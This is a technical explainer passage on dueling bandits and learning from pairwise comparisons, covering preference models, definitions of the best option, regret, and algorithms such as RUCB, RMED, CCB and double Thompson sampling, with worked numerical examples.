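# Exploring with pairwise comparisons in bandits and reward models

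## Learning which option is best from comparisons

In each round of a dueling bandit problem, a learner (an algorithm) picks two options, shows them to someone, and observes only which one that person prefers. Over many rounds, the learner has to find the best option, often while avoiding showing poor ones. The word "bandit" comes from slot machines. In the older multi-armed bandit problem, the learner faces a row of slot machines, pulls one arm per round, and receives a numerical payoff. Papers on both problems call an option an "arm".

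### Search rankings and written answers

The problem began with search engines, whose engineers may have several candidate rankers (functions that order documents) and no dependable way to score them one at a time. Expert judgments of relevance are expensive and don't account for who is searching and why. Clicks are easy to collect, but users tend to click on results near the top of the page even when they aren't relevant. Yue and Joachims (2009), in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*, therefore relied on interleaving, which Radlinski and colleagues had described a year earlier. The engine merges the results of two rankers into one list, and the user's clicks on that list indicate which ranker served the user better, but not how good either one is in absolute terms.

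In that first version, each option was a ranker defined by a vector of weights, so the options formed a continuous space. The learner kept a current vector, compared it with a neighbour a small step away in a random direction, and moved towards the neighbour whenever the neighbour won. Yue and Joachims proved that the total shortfall of the rankers shown over T rounds grows no faster than T^(3/4), up to a constant. The bound on the average shortfall per round therefore shrinks like T^(−1/4), and halving it takes sixteen times as many rounds. All their experiments, including those on a web-search dataset from Microsoft, used simulated users.

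In *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, Yue, Broder and colleagues worked at the same time on a short, fixed list of K options. Their main example is an intranet search system newly installed for a customer, with K built-in rankers. The system has to learn from the clicks of the customer's staff which ranker suits the customer's documents, and each search answered by a poor ranker is a small loss. They also mention the taste of food and the attractiveness of products, which people can easily compare but can't readily rate on a scale.

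Comparisons can also be used to judge written answers. A rater reads a prompt and two answers from a language model, then picks the better one. This doesn't require every rater to use a scale in the same way, as marks out of ten would. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's choices between its outputs. The answers are the options, and the prompt is the *context*, which is information that the learner receives before it chooses and that the best option depends on. The set of possible answers is practically endless and a given prompt may never recur, so the learner has to apply what it learns on one prompt to others. Choosing from a short list of rankers with no context is a much simpler problem.

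### Preference probabilities and rewards

For one context and K options, let p(i,j) be the probability that option i wins when a rater compares it with option j. These probabilities form the K × K *preference matrix*. One of the two options must win, so p(j,i) = 1 − p(i,j). An option compared with itself wins half the time, so p(i,i) = 1/2. That leaves K(K−1)/2 unknown probabilities, which is 10 for five options and 4,950 for a hundred.

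*Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, a survey by Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018), describes the standard setting, in which these probabilities are fixed over time and each comparison is an independent draw. Yue and Joachims interpret p(i,j) as the fraction of users who prefer i to j. A value of 0.7 may therefore mean that every user's choice varies between comparisons, or that 70% of users consistently prefer i, and the matrix does not distinguish the two.

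With no further assumption the learner has to estimate every pair separately. The *Bradley-Terry model*, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, ties the pairs together. It gives each option i a single number, its reward r(i), and sets

p(i,j) = σ(r(i) − r(j)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns a reward difference of zero into a probability of one half and a large positive difference into a probability near one. Suppose three answers to a prompt have rewards 2, 1 and 0. The first then beats the second with probability σ(1) = 0.731 and the third with probability σ(2) = 0.881, and the second beats the third with probability 0.731.

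Now add 10 to every reward. The answers have rewards 12, 11 and 10, the differences are what they were, and so are all three probabilities. In general, for any constant c,

σ((r(i) + c) − (r(j) + c)) = σ(r(i) − r(j)).

Therefore, no number of comparisons can reveal c. Only differences between rewards can be learned, so three excellent answers can produce the same data as three terrible ones. People who fit such models usually set c by convention, for instance by making one reward zero. If raters only compare answers to the same prompt, c can also differ between prompts, so a reward of 3 on one prompt and a reward of 1 on another do not show which answer is better. The spread of the rewards does affect the data. Doubling the rewards to 4, 2 and 0 raises the three probabilities to 0.881, 0.982 and 0.881, which describes raters who choose more consistently.

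### What "best" means

If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the best option is the one with the highest reward. It beats every other option more than half the time, and it beats any third option more often than a rival does. Without the model, "best" has to be defined, and three definitions are common.

- The *Condorcet winner* is an option that beats every other option with probability above one half.
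- A *Copeland winner* is an option that beats the largest number of other options, where "beats" again means a probability above one half.
- The *Borda winner* is the option with the highest average probability of winning. Its Borda score is the mean of p(i,j) over the other K − 1 options, or equivalently its chance against an opponent drawn at random.

*Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits* (Wu and Liu, 2016) gives an example in which these definitions disagree about which option is best. Option 1 beats each other option with probability 0.501. Option 2 beats option 1 with probability 0.499 and every other option with probability 1. The preference matrix below is for five options, with options 3 to 5 assumed to be evenly matched with one another to complete the table.

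| | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 | against 4 | against 5 | options beaten | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 0.5 | 0.501 | 0.501 | 0.501 | 0.501 | 4 | 0.501 |
| Option 2 | 0.499 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.875 |
| Option 3 | 0.499 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.375 |
| Option 4 | 0.499 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.375 |
| Option 5 | 0.499 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.375 |

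Option 1 beats all four rivals, so it is both the Condorcet winner and the Copeland winner. The Borda winner is option 2, whose score is (0.499 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 4, or about 0.875. No set of Bradley-Terry rewards can produce this table. The first row would put options 2 to 5 the same distance below option 1, so their rewards would be equal, but option 2 always beats option 3.

Researchers disagree about whether the learner should look for the Condorcet winner or the Borda winner. Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues (2013), in *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem*, argue for the Condorcet winner because the aim is to satisfy users, and users choosing directly between the two prefer it. In their view, how either fares against the other options doesn't matter. Jamieson, Katariya and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Dueling Bandits*, argue for the Borda winner, using a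 nearly identical example (0.51 in place of 0.501) about T-shirt designs. One design narrowly beats every other, while a second loses narrowly to the first and beats the rest by wide margins. They find it clear that the second should win. They add that small errors in estimating the preference matrix can change which option is the Condorcet winner when its win probabilities are close to one half, whereas an average is more robust.

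The number of comparisons needed to find each winner also differs enormously. After n comparisons of one pair, the observed share of wins has a standard error of about 0.5/√n when the two options are close. Reducing that error to half of option 1's 0.001 margin takes a million comparisons for one pair alone. For the Borda winner, Jamieson and colleagues give a sufficient number of comparisons that grows with the sum of 1/gap² over the other options, where the gap is the difference in Borda score. In the table that sum is about 19, before constants and logarithmic factors. The Borda problem also reduces to an ordinary bandit, because comparing option i with a random opponent counts as one pull of arm i, with a payoff of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss.

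Still, an option's Borda score depends on which other options are in the list, a weakness that the T-shirt example doesn't show. Without options 3 to 5, which nobody would choose anyway, option 1 becomes the Borda winner, 0.501 to 0.499. Removing other options cannot change a Condorcet winner, because it beats them all. If the choice is between two finalists, the argument of Zoghi and colleagues is hard to fault, but if the list is a fair sample of what users would otherwise get, the Borda score measures something they would notice.

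A Condorcet winner may not exist. If one entry of the table is changed so that option 5 beats option 1 with probability 0.501, the preferences become cyclic, because option 1 beats option 2, option 2 beats option 5 and option 5 beats option 1. Every option then loses to at least one other. Jamieson and colleagues found no Condorcet winner in the matrix they built from a public web-search dataset. In *Copeland Dueling Bandits*, Zoghi, Karnin and colleagues (2015) show realistic cases of ranker evaluation in which the chance that a Condorcet winner exists falls rapidly as the number of rankers grows. They warn that an algorithm that assumes there is one may not reach a decision even after many comparisons.

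A Copeland winner always exists, though several options may tie. In the altered table, options 1 and 2 tie with three wins each. Adding an exact duplicate of option 5 breaks the tie, because option 2 gains a fourth win and option 1 another loss, even though the duplicate offers nothing new. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2015) criticizes both the Copeland and the Borda winner for this sensitivity to duplicates. It prefers the von Neumann winner, a lottery over the options that wins at least half the time against any single one.

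Much of the theory nevertheless assumes that a Condorcet winner exists, because this assumption is weaker than Bradley-Terry and gives a single clear target. Researchers are still studying how many comparisons it takes to identify that winner, which is the subject of *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits* (2026).

### Two kinds of regret

Regret measures how much worse the learner's choices are than the best choice. Write * for the Condorcet winner. If the learner shows options i and j in a round, Zoghi and colleagues set the regret of that round at

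½ [ (p(*,i) − ½) + (p(*,j) − ½) ],

which is the average margin by which the best option would beat the two on display. *Cumulative regret* is the sum over all rounds. Yue and Joachims add the two margins without halving them, so their figures come out twice as large for the same behaviour.

With the earlier three answers, whose rewards are 2, 1 and 0, a round that pairs the best with the second has a regret of 0.231/2, or 0.116. Pairing the best with the worst gives 0.190, and pairing the second with the worst gives 0.306. A learner that shows each pair a hundred times accumulates a regret of about 61. After those 300 rounds, it will almost certainly know which answer is best. *Simple regret* is the margin by which the best option would beat the one the learner finally recommends. Here it is zero if the recommendation is correct, 0.231 if the learner names the second answer and 0.381 if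 it names the third.

Cumulative regret is the right goal when the people comparing the options are also the system's intended users. On a live search engine, each comparison is somebody's search, and showing bad results to a thousand users is a real loss even if the engineers learn a lot from it. Simple regret fits a separate testing phase. When a panel of paid raters judges draft answers before release, each judgment costs the same whether the drafts are good or bad, and only the quality of what is released afterwards matters. A related goal is to identify the best option at a fixed level of confidence with as few comparisons as possible. Busa-Fekete and colleagues call the number of comparisons needed the "sample complexity", and point out that it counts every comparison equally, whereas cumulative regret depends on which options the learner showed.

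The goals differ sharply when margins are small. Telling apart two options that differ by a margin Δ takes on the order of 1/Δ² comparisons. If each comparison adds about Δ to the regret, the total is on the order of 1/Δ. The regret bound of Yue and colleagues matches this, growing with K log T divided by the smallest margin. Near-ties therefore add a lot of regret for a learner that must keep comparing until it is sure. They hardly affect simple regret, because picking the worse of two options that differ by 0.001 adds only 0.001.

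Some algorithms serve both goals by exploring until they have identified the best option with high probability, then showing that option for all remaining rounds. Yue and colleagues do this and set the permitted chance of error at 1/T, where T is the total number of rounds, so the risk of showing a wrong option for all the remaining rounds adds only a constant to the expected regret. This requires knowing T in advance. Zoghi and colleagues object that T is hard to guess in practice, and that a guess that is too high makes the algorithm explore more than it needs to, while one that is too low runs out before the algorithm has identified the best option.

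Any oddity in the definition of "best" also carries over to regret. In the five-option table, showing option 2 against itself adds 0.001 to the regret each round, and so does showing option 3 against itself, although every rater prefers option 2 to option 3. The two are equal because regret depends only on how each option does against option 1. Wu and Liu instead measure the shortfall in the share of rivals that an option beats, which gives a regret of 0.25 for option 2 and 1 for option 3.

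### The pair that costs nothing and teaches nothing

In an ordinary bandit, a learner that plays the best option collects the highest expected reward and also refines its estimate of that reward. If the learner has overestimated an option, playing it again tends to correct the error, because rewards lower than estimated bring the average down.

Duels break this link because a round adds nothing to cumulative regret only when the learner compares the best option with itself. Comparing any option with itself is a coin toss, p(i,i) = 1/2, however good the option is. Wu and Liu point out that a good learner must eventually compare the winner with itself, and from then on it gathers no information. A learner that settles on the wrong option sees the same coin tosses, so it cannot tell that it is wrong. Its records do not change, so it may keep making the same choice. The selection rule therefore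 needs something to break the loop, such as a margin of doubt that widens as rounds pass, or fresh randomness in every round.

A learner that sees only comparisons cannot monitor its own regret. An ordinary bandit algorithm at least observes the payoffs it collects. A duel shows which option won, but not how far both options fall short of the best one, so the learner has to infer its regret from the same uncertain estimates that guide its choices.

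The severity of the conflict depends on how regret counts the worse option. Yue and colleagues also define a weak regret, which counts only the better of the two options shown. This suits a user who reads two answers and keeps the one they like. Under weak regret, the learner can pair the best option with a challenger in every round and keep learning without adding regret. Busa-Fekete and colleagues report an algorithm by Chen and Frazier whose expected weak regret stays below a constant however many rounds it runs, while the regret of its counterpart for the version that counts both options grows with the logarithm of T. The conflict disappears for simple regret, because a learner that isn't penalized for showing poor options never has a reason to compare an option with itself.

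### Uncertainty worth reducing

To choose which comparisons are worth making, a learner has to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose options A and B have met four times and won twice each, while C and D have met 4,000 times and won 2,000 each. The best estimate of the probability that the first option wins is 0.5 for both pairs, and the next answer is equally unpredictable for both. But the true probability for A and B could easily be 0.3 or 0.7, since the standard error is 0.25, whereas for C and D it is 0.008. *Epistemic uncertainty* is the part that more data would remove, and nearly all of it is about A and B. What remains for C and D is noise from raters disagreeing with one another or with themselves, which more comparisons would not remove.

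The variance of a single answer (scored 1 if the first option wins and 0 if it loses) splits accordingly. If the learner treats p itself as uncertain,

variance of the answer = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p.

The first term is noise and the second is epistemic. For a learner that initially treats every value of p as equally likely, the noise term is 0.214 and the epistemic term is 0.036 after the four comparisons of A and B. After the 4,000 comparisons of C and D, they are 0.2499 and 0.00006. The sum is 0.25 in both cases, so a rule that chose the pair with the least predictable answer would rate the two pairs equally and could waste thousands of questions on C and D. Even a precise estimate of p may not show which option is better. Busa-Fekete and colleagues note that if p is exactly one half, no finite number of comparisons can decide. A sensible learner therefore has to be able to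 stop comparing such a pair.

*Optimism* treats epistemic uncertainty as a reason to try an option. The learner puts an interval of plausible values around each estimate and chooses the option whose interval reaches highest. Suppose option A has beaten a reference option in 60 of 100 comparisons, option B has beaten it in 5 of 10, and each interval extends 1/√n on either side of the estimate, where n is the number of comparisons. A's interval reaches 0.60 + 0.10 = 0.70 and B's reaches 0.50 + 0.32 = 0.82, so the learner tries B although its record is worse. If B turns out to be good, the learner has found a better option. If not, the new comparisons shrink B's interval and the learner returns to A. The learner wastes few comparisons on noise, because the width of an interval depends on how many comparisons it has made and not on how evenly they split.

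*Posterior sampling*, also known as Thompson sampling after a 1933 proposal, chooses options by random draw rather than by the favourable end of an interval. The learner keeps a probability distribution over the possible preference matrices or rewards, called the posterior, which combines its initial beliefs with the comparisons so far. Each round it draws one possibility from the posterior and acts as if it were true. In an ordinary bandit, if an option has a 20 per cent chance of being the best given the evidence, the learner therefore chooses it with 20 per cent probability. That probability falls towards zero if further evidence goes against the option. Wu and Liu cite experiments on ordinary bandits in which this method had lower regret than its competitors and was more robust. A duel needs two options, but one draw gives only one best option, and comparing that option with itself would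 teach the learner nothing.

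## Choosing pairs by optimism from a table of wins

Optimism, like posterior sampling, selects only one option, but a duel needs two. The earliest algorithms for a fixed list of options compared them until some had clearly lost, then dropped the losers, without using optimism.

### Elimination

Interleaved Filter, by Yue and colleagues, compares one reference option with all the others and drops each option that clearly loses to it. An option that clearly beats the reference replaces it. Beat the Mean, by Yue and Joachims, scores each option by its average result against the remaining options. It always tests the option with the fewest comparisons and drops any option whose average falls too low. Condorcet SAVAGE, by Urvoy and colleagues, compares random pairs and drops an option when another beats it by a wide margin.

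Interleaved Filter, Beat the Mean and SAVAGE all use the total number of rounds T to set their parameters. Interleaved Filter also requires a complete ranking of the options in which p(i,k) is at least as large as p(i,j) and p(j,k) whenever i ranks above j and j above k. Beat the Mean allows violations of this condition up to a factor γ, but the user has to supply γ. Its regret bound grows with the seventh power of γ. Zoghi and colleagues calculated γ for sets of search rankers and got 4.85 for 16 rankers and 47.3 for 64. The seventh powers are about 63,000 and 500 billion, so the bound is almost uninformative. A user who sets γ too low risks getting the Borda winner instead of the Condorcet winner. SAVAGE requires only that a Condorcet winner exists, but its regret bound grows with K² log T.

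Researchers still develop methods that first identify the best option and then exploit it. *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit* (2026) uses one identification routine for several goals. To minimize the regret that counts both options, it alternates new identifications with rounds that compare the identified option with itself. One version does not need to know T.

### Relative Upper Confidence Bound

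Relative Upper Confidence Bound (RUCB), which Zoghi and colleagues introduced in 2013, assumes a Condorcet winner exists but doesn't require knowing T or γ. It never permanently drops an option. Each round t has five steps.

1. Read the win table, in which w(i,j) is the number of times option i has beaten option j. The pair has met n(i,j) = w(i,j) + w(j,i) times.
2. Compute an upper bound for every ordered pair, u(i,j) = w(i,j)/n(i,j) + √(α ln t / n(i,j)). The first term is the win rate and the second is a bonus for uncertainty, whose size depends on a constant α > 1/2. Set u(i,i) = 1/2. A pair that has never met gets an upper bound of 2.
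3. Put in a pool every option i with u(i,j) ≥ 1/2 against all j. These are the options that could still be the Condorcet winner. Draw the champion c at random from the pool, or from all options if the pool is empty.
4. Choose as challenger the option j with the highest u(j,c). The champion itself takes part in this choice, with u(c,c) = 1/2.
5. Show the pair, and add one to w(c,j) or w(j,c) according to who won.

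If the learner stops, it recommends the option that has won more than half its comparisons against the largest number of rivals.

RUCB uses the same bonus in steps 3 and 4. In step 3 the learner adds it to an option's own win rates, so an option with a short or mediocre record can still become champion. In step 4 the learner adds it to the rivals' win rates against the champion. A rival whose upper bound is above 1/2 might be better than the champion, so it takes precedence over the champion itself, whose value is 1/2. The learner therefore compares the champion with itself only when every rival's upper bound against it has fallen to 1/2 or below, which keeps RUCB from settling too early. If it does settle on the wrong option, ln t keeps growing while n stays the same, so some rival's upper bound eventually rises above 1/2 again and the learner tests that rival.

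### An example with three options

Suppose α = 0.51, the learner has reached round 61, and each pair of options A, B and C has met 20 times. A has beaten B 12 times, A has beaten C 15 times, and B has beaten C 11 times. The bonus is the same for every pair, √(0.51 × ln 61 / 20) = √(0.51 × 4.11 / 20), or about 0.32. Adding it to the win rates gives these upper bounds:

| | against A | against B | against C |
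|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| B | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| C | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.50 |

No entry is below 0.5, so all three options stay in the pool, including C, which has lost to both of the others. Each becomes champion with probability 1/3. If A is champion, the learner reads the column for A and picks B (0.72) over C (0.57). If B or C is champion, the challenger is A. The learner therefore compares A with B with probability 2/3 and A with C with probability 1/3. It never compares B with C, which would teach it little about which option is best. If A beats B, B's upper bound against A falls from 0.72 to 0.70 in round 62. If B wins, the bound rises to 0.75.

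Suppose that by round 1,000 A has won 75 of 100 comparisons with C. C's win rate against A is still 0.25, but the bonus has shrunk to √(0.51 × 6.91 / 100) = 0.19. C's upper bound is therefore 0.44, so it leaves the pool and cannot be champion. It cannot be A's challenger either, because A's upper bound against itself is higher, at 0.5. If A and C never met again, C would return to the pool at about round 210,000, because the bonus grows with ln t. B takes more comparisons to rule out. If its win rate against A stays at 0.4, its upper bound falls below 1/2 only after 51 ln t comparisons with A, which is about 350 at round 1,000.

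### Why the regret is logarithmic

Write Δ(i) for the margin p(*,i) − 1/2 by which the Condorcet winner beats option i. Zoghi and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, RUCB's regret after t rounds is at most a constant plus ln t times the sum, over all pairs i and j, of

[4α / min(Δ(i)², Δ(j)²)] × [Δ(i) + Δ(j)] / 2.

The first factor, multiplied by ln t, limits how often the algorithm can compare the pair, and the second is the regret from each comparison. For a pair that includes the winner, whose margin is zero, the minimum is the other option's squared margin. The bound holds for all t simultaneously.

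The proof starts from the fact that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every true probability lies inside its interval after a certain round C(δ). Suppose the learner then picks a champion i that is not the best option, and a challenger j. Since i was in the pool, u(i,j) is at least 1/2. Since j had the highest upper bound against i, u(j,i) is at least the best option's upper bound against i, which is at least 1/2 + Δ(i). The lower end of i's interval against j is 1 − u(j,i), so it is at most 1/2 − Δ(i), and the interval is at least Δ(i) wide. But the width is 2√(α ln t / n), which drops below Δ(i) once the pair has been compared more than 4α ln t / Δ(i)² times. The learner then cannot pick i as champion and j as challenger again until ln t has grown. A similar argument covers the rounds in which the best option is champion.

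This count is conservative. In the example, it allows 225 comparisons between C and A by round 1,000, but C drops out after about 56 if its win rate stays at 0.25.

Because the sum runs over all pairs, the bound grows with K² ln t. The version of RUCB that Zoghi and colleagues published in 2014 reduces this growth to K ln t by changing the draw in step 3. When only one option is left in the pool, the learner records it as the presumed best. As long as that option stays in the pool, it becomes champion with probability 1/2, and the other options in the pool share the remaining half. Comparisons with the winner then remove most options from the pool, so the learner doesn't have to settle every pair of losers. Komiyama, Honda and colleagues (2015), in *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem*, implemented both versions and found that they performed about equally well,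 so the change mainly helps the proof.

### Experiments with search rankers

Zoghi and colleagues tested RUCB on LETOR NP2004, a public collection of search queries and documents with relevance labels. They built 64 rankers, each of which orders documents by a single feature, such as PageRank. For every pair, they ran 4,000 interleaved comparisons with simulated users, whose clicks depended on the relevance labels. They treated the win rates as the true preference matrix and drew each duel's outcome at random from it. They ran RUCB with α = 0.51 on random sets of 16, 32 and 64 rankers, 100 times each, for up to 4.5 million rounds. Beat the Mean and Condorcet SAVAGE need T in advance, so the researchers ran these from scratch for a range of T values between 1,000 and 4.5 million.

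In the long run, RUCB accumulated between a fifth and a tenth of the regret of Condorcet SAVAGE, and it reached higher accuracy in about 20% of the time SAVAGE took. Beat the Mean did even worse than SAVAGE, but the data violated its assumptions more severely as the number of rankers grew. The comparison with SAVAGE is more informative because both algorithms assume only that a Condorcet winner exists, and more than 97% of the possible sets of rankers of each size had one. The experiments did not involve live users, whose preferences may drift or depend on the query.

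### The fewest comparisons any learner can make

Komiyama and colleagues also asked how much room for improvement RUCB leaves. Their lower bound applies to every algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than any power of T on all matrices with a Condorcet winner. This condition excludes an algorithm that always shows option 3 and does well only when option 3 happens to be best. The bound uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence between a coin with probability p and a fair coin,

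d(p, 1/2) = p ln(2p) + (1 − p) ln(2(1 − p)),

which measures how much evidence one comparison gives, on average, that the pair is not evenly matched. To rule out option i by comparing it with a single option j that beats it, the learner needs about ln T / d(p(i,j), 1/2) comparisons when T is large. If it uses several such options, the comparisons, each weighted by its divergence, must add up to ln T.

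The logarithm arises because the learner, like the algorithm of Yue and colleagues, must keep its chance of a lasting mistake to about 1/T. After n comparisons of the pair, the chance that the results are misleading is roughly e^(−nd). Setting this equal to 1/T gives n = ln T / d.

For p = 0.6 the divergence is 0.0201, so distinguishing p from one half takes about 50 ln T comparisons, or 690 if T is one million. For p = 0.501 the divergence is 0.000002, so it takes about 500,000 ln T comparisons, or 6.9 million if T is one million, which is more than the number of rounds. Even a learner that compared only this pair would have enough rounds only if T exceeded about 8 million. Choosing pairs more cleverly cannot remove the need for these comparisons.

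To turn the count into regret, the learner picks for each losing option i the opponent j that minimizes (Δ(i) + Δ(j)) / (2 d(p(i,j), 1/2)), and adds up these values. If the win rates in the example are the true probabilities, the lower bound is about 3.4 ln T, while the 2013 proof for RUCB guarantees at most about 50 ln T plus its constant. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (2026) uses a 2015 bound of this form to derive one for a problem where the learner shows more than two options at a time.

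The opponent that rules out an option with the least regret need not be the Condorcet winner. Komiyama and colleagues construct a case in which option 1 beats options 2, 3 and 4 with probability 0.6 each, while 2 beats 3, 3 beats 4 and 4 beats 2, each with probability 0.9. Each comparison of option 2 with option 1 adds 0.05 to the regret, and it takes 50 ln T of them to prove that option 2 is not the Condorcet winner, for a total of 2.5 ln T. Each comparison with option 4 adds 0.1, but 2.7 ln T of them are enough, for a total of 0.27 ln T.

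### An algorithm that reaches the lower bound

Relative Minimum Empirical Divergence (RMED), from the same paper, replaces intervals with a running total of the evidence against each option. The total for option i, written I(i), covers every rival that i has failed to beat more than half the time. For each of these rivals, the learner multiplies the number of comparisons between the two by the divergence of the observed win rate from 1/2, then adds up the results. The value e^(−I(i)) acts as a likelihood that i is the Condorcet winner. An option remains a candidate as long as its total is within ln t + f(K) of the smallest total, where f(K) grows with the number of options, K.

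In the example at round 61, I(A) is 0 because A leads both rivals. I(B) is 20 × 0.0201 = 0.40, and I(C) is 20 × (0.131 + 0.005) = 2.7. All three remain candidates because these values are below ln 61, which is 4.1. At round 1,000, C's 100 comparisons with A are enough to raise I(C) to 13.1. The threshold is then ln 1,000, or 6.9, plus an allowance of about 0.9 at the setting used in the experiments, so C is no longer a candidate, as under RUCB.

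The simplest version, RMED1, goes through the candidates in turn and compares each with the current leader if the leader is ahead of it. When the leader's own turn comes, RMED1 compares it with itself. It can therefore compare A with A as early as round 61, but it doesn't keep doing so because B and C still get their turns. RMED1's regret matches the lower bound when the winner is the opponent that rules out every other option with the least regret. RMED2 estimates which opponent does this for each option and mostly uses that one. Komiyama and colleagues proved that a variant of RMED2 that knows T matches the lower bound for any matrix with a Condorcet winner. They believe RMED2 does too but have not proved it.

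They compared the algorithms on simulated duels from several preference matrices, including ones for rankers from a Microsoft search dataset, six retrieval functions from an academic search engine, and 5,000 Japanese people's preferences among 16 kinds of sushi. RMED1 had less than half the regret of RUCB on every matrix except the cyclic one above, where RMED2 did much better than RMED1. With 16 search rankers, using the winner as opponent added at most 1.2% more regret, on average, than using the opponent that minimizes regret. The cyclic case is therefore a weakness of RMED1 but seems to be rare among rankers. The allowance f(K) matters more, since without it RMED1's regret with 128 rankers was 100 times its regret with 16. Wu and Liu later compared RUCB, RMED and other algorithms with double Thompson sampling, which chooses both options by random draws from a posterior.

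### When no option beats all the others

RUCB fails without a Condorcet winner. Once the learner has enough data, every option has an upper bound below 1/2 against some option that beats it. The pool is then empty, so step 3 draws the champion at random from all options. In a test with five rankers and no Condorcet winner, Zoghi and colleagues found that RUCB's regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds.

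Their Copeland Confidence Bound (CCB) looks for a Copeland winner instead. It computes the same upper bounds as RUCB and gets a lower bound for each pair by subtracting the bonus. An option's optimistic score is the number of rivals against which its upper bound is at least 1/2, and its pessimistic score is the number against which its lower bound is at least 1/2. The learner usually draws the champion from the options with the highest optimistic score. The rivals that could lower the champion's score are those whose interval against it still includes 1/2, and the learner picks the one with the highest upper bound as the challenger. If there are no such rivals, it compares the champion with itself.

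In the example, A wins 75 of 100 comparisons with C, which gives A a lower bound of 0.56 against C. RUCB rules out C because of this one confident loss. CCB keeps C as a possible winner if the other two pairs are still undecided, because C's optimistic score and A's pessimistic score are both 1. If B turned out to beat A, and C to beat B, all three would tie with one win each.

Proving that an option is not a Copeland winner therefore takes more than one loss. If a Copeland winner loses to L options, the learner has to find L + 1 options that beat the one it wants to rule out. CCB keeps a short list of such opponents for each option and favours them when it picks a challenger, so it doesn't have to retest all K − 1 rivals. If L and the number of tied winners stay small, the regret bound grows like K² + K ln T, compared with K² ln T for earlier Copeland methods. In the five-ranker test, CCB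 had the lowest regret of all the algorithms. The definition of winner affects the outcome in such data, since the Copeland and Borda winners overlapped in only 51% of the matrices that Zoghi and colleagues sampled from 136 rankers.

Komiyama, Honda and Nakagawa (2016), in *Copeland Dueling Bandit Problem*, derived the corresponding lower bound and a version of RMED that reaches it, but had no fast way to compute its choices. On random sets of 16 rankers, the coefficient of ln T was 670 for the best possible algorithm, 730 for their faster approximation and 880,000 for CCB's proven bound. On a set of 16 rankers with no Condorcet winner, CCB's measured regret was only somewhat more than three times that of the faster approximation, so most of the thousandfold gap comes from CCB's bound being loose. RMED1 had the lowest regret when a Condorcet winner existed but a large regret when none did.

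### Wide intervals, the constant α and the number of pairs

RUCB's intervals are wide because they have to hold for every pair at every round. In the example at round 61, the bonus is 2.9 times the standard error of an evenly matched pair, and by round one million it is 5.3 times. If A's observed win rate over B were 0.6, 68 comparisons would be enough to conclude that A is better in a single one-sided test at the 5% level, while RUCB would need about 350 at round 1,000. The extra comparisons are justified if a wrong choice would affect users for millions of rounds. If the aim is to pick a good answer with a few hundred paid judgments, RUCB may never rule out any answer.

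Reducing α narrows the intervals but weakens the guarantee. With α = 1, option C would still be in the pool at round 1,000, with an upper bound of 0.51. At that setting, with three options and δ = 0.05, the formula for C(δ), the round after which the intervals are reliable, gives 540. With α = 0.51, the value used in the experiments, it gives more than 10^198. The constant in the regret bound grows with C(δ), so the bound is too loose to be useful for the runs in which RUCB performed well. The experiments show that RUCB works well on those matrices at that setting, but not that a user can safely lower α elsewhere.

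Long lists are also difficult, because 64 options form 2,016 pairs and 200 options form 19,900. Zoghi and colleagues mention that the search engine Bing ran 200 experiments at once on any given day. For K = 200, the K² term in CCB's bound is larger than K ln T until about 10^87 rounds, when ln T reaches 200. Their alternative for long lists, Scalable Copeland Bandits, compares an option with a randomly chosen rival until one has clearly won, then counts the result as a single payoff of 1 or 0 in an ordinary bandit. Its bound grows like K ln K ln T, with no K² term, and it had much lower regret than CCB on an artificial problem with 500 options. However, it can waste many comparisons on two poor options that are nearly equal.

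A thousand candidate answers to one prompt form 499,500 pairs, and in all these methods, judging one pair does not change the estimated win rates of the others.

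## Choosing pairs by posterior sampling from a table of wins

Double Thompson sampling (D-TS), which Wu and Liu introduced in 2016, uses the same table of wins as RUCB. The learner samples from the posterior twice, once for each side of the duel. It first uses confidence bounds to exclude some options, then uses the samples to choose among the rest.

### A belief about every pair

For every pair, the learner keeps a probability distribution over the unknown p(i,j). At the start, all values between 0 and 1 are equally plausible. By Bayes' rule, each win of i over j multiplies the density at p by p, and each loss multiplies it by 1 − p. The density is therefore proportional to

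p^w(i,j) × (1 − p)^w(j,i),

which is the Beta distribution with parameters w(i,j) + 1 and w(j,i) + 1. If A has beaten B in 12 of 20 comparisons, the belief about p(A,B) is Beta(13, 9), with a mean of 0.59 and a standard deviation of 0.10. Another comparison adds one to one of the two parameters, and no other computation is necessary.

### The steps of double Thompson sampling

Each round t has six steps.

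1. Compute RUCB's upper bound for every pair, and a lower bound by subtracting the same bonus from the win rate.
2. For each option, count the rivals against which its upper bound is above 1/2. Keep only the options with the highest count as candidates for first place.
3. Draw a value θ(i,j) for every pair from Beta(w(i,j) + 1, w(j,i) + 1), and set θ(j,i) = 1 − θ(i,j). The first option, c, is the candidate that beats the most rivals in this draw, meaning that θ(c,j) is above 1/2. Break ties at random.
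4. Draw a new value for each rival's chance of beating c, independently of step 3. Give c itself the value 1/2.
5. Leave out any rival whose lower bound against c is above 1/2, because it almost certainly beats c already. Of the remaining options, including c, the one with the highest value becomes the challenger.
6. Show the pair and add one to the winner's count.

Wu and Liu describe step 3 as majority voting. An option doesn't have to beat every rival in the draw, so the best option can still come first if an unlucky draw puts it below one or two others.

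### The example with three options

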